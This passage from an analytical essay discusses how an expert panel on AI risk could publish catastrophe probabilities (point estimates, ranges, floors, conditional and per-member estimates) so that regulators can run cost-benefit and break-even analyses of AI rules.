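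Ranges have a different weakness, because readers' existing views can affect which values inside a range they consider most likely. Dieckmann and colleagues found this effect in *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), and it shrank when they showed people how the probability was distributed across the range. A panel that published "1% to 10%" without saying where most estimates lay would leave readers free to choose the end they preferred.

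### Forms a panel could publish

A panel can choose among several forms, and each suits different decisions.

| Form | Example | Useful for | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point probability | 3% by 2050 | Calculating an expected loss | Treating a rough judgment as a measurement |
| Range | 1% to 10% by 2050 | Checking whether a rule passes at both ends | Quoting only one end |
| Probability floor | At least 1% by 2050 | Justifying cheap rules | Treating the minimum as the best estimate |
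| Probabilities under different policies | 4% without required testing, 3% with it | Estimating what a rule achieves | Crediting one rule with the effect of many |
| Scenarios with losses but no likelihoods | An engineered epidemic that kills a million people | Emergency planning and break-even analysis | Choosing only frightening or only mild cases |

A point probability is the easiest to use, but regulators would need the mean of the panel members' estimates, not the median, to calculate an expected loss.

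A panel would need the least agreement about the size of the risk if it published only a floor, meaning a minimum probability. If a catastrophe would kill a million people and a rule would remove a tenth of the risk, a rule costing $200 million would break even at a probability of about 0.5% by 2050. A floor of 1% would be enough to justify it. A $2 billion rule would break even at about 4.7%. A 1% floor wouldn't justify that rule, but it wouldn't be a reason to reject it either, because the true risk may be higher.

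Requiring consensus could make a probability floor too low to be useful. Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, told the July briefing that its findings were "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because they were the minimum all the members agreed on. If a panel set its floor this way, one member who put the risk at 0.001% could pull it down to that level. A panel could instead publish the figure that, say, 90% of its members consider a safe minimum.

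Scenarios without likelihoods are closest to what the two bodies already produce, although the OECD's scenarios describe AI's abilities and don't estimate any harm in money. An agency could use a scenario's loss in a break-even analysis, but the scenario wouldn't help it judge whether its rule lowers the risk enough. Readers might also assume that every scenario in a list is equally likely.

Probabilities under different policies come closest to what a cost-benefit analysis needs. In the table's example, testing lowers the risk by one percentage point over 24 years. If the loss would be $10 trillion, that reduction is worth $100 billion, or about $4.2 billion a year, more than the $2 billion cost. The panel would have to describe the testing requirement precisely and hold other policies constant. Otherwise, members might include the effects of licensing or treaties that they expected to come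 with it.

The 2026 safety report contains a similar conditional forecast. The forecasters raised to 18% their estimate of the chance that AI would make six years' progress in two years, on the condition that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. That condition is about technology, and one about policy would be more sensitive. If a panel said testing lowered the risk by a quarter, opponents of testing would probably accuse the panel of telling governments to require it, even though the panel had only estimated its effect.

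Experts may disagree almost as much when they are asked to assume the same conditions. Bengio told the briefing that economists who disagree about AI's effects typically have different expectations of how the technology will develop. But in the forecasting exercise that the United Nations panel cites on productivity, the vast majority of the disagreement remained even when experts considered the same scenario for AI progress. Experts on catastrophic risk might similarly disagree about what testing would achieve even if they agreed about how capable AI will become.

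A panel could publish each member's estimates of the probability of catastrophe with and without the rule. One member might estimate 4% without the rule and 3% with it, and another 0.4% and 0.39%. If a catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss, the rule is worth $100 billion over the whole period by the first member's estimates and $1 billion by the second's. An agency could average the reductions and show how many members' estimates would justify the rule's cost. The UN panel can issue briefs on particular topics before its first full report in 2027, and says it is ready to take on tasks from member states. Governments could therefore ask it to try this for one well-defined rule.
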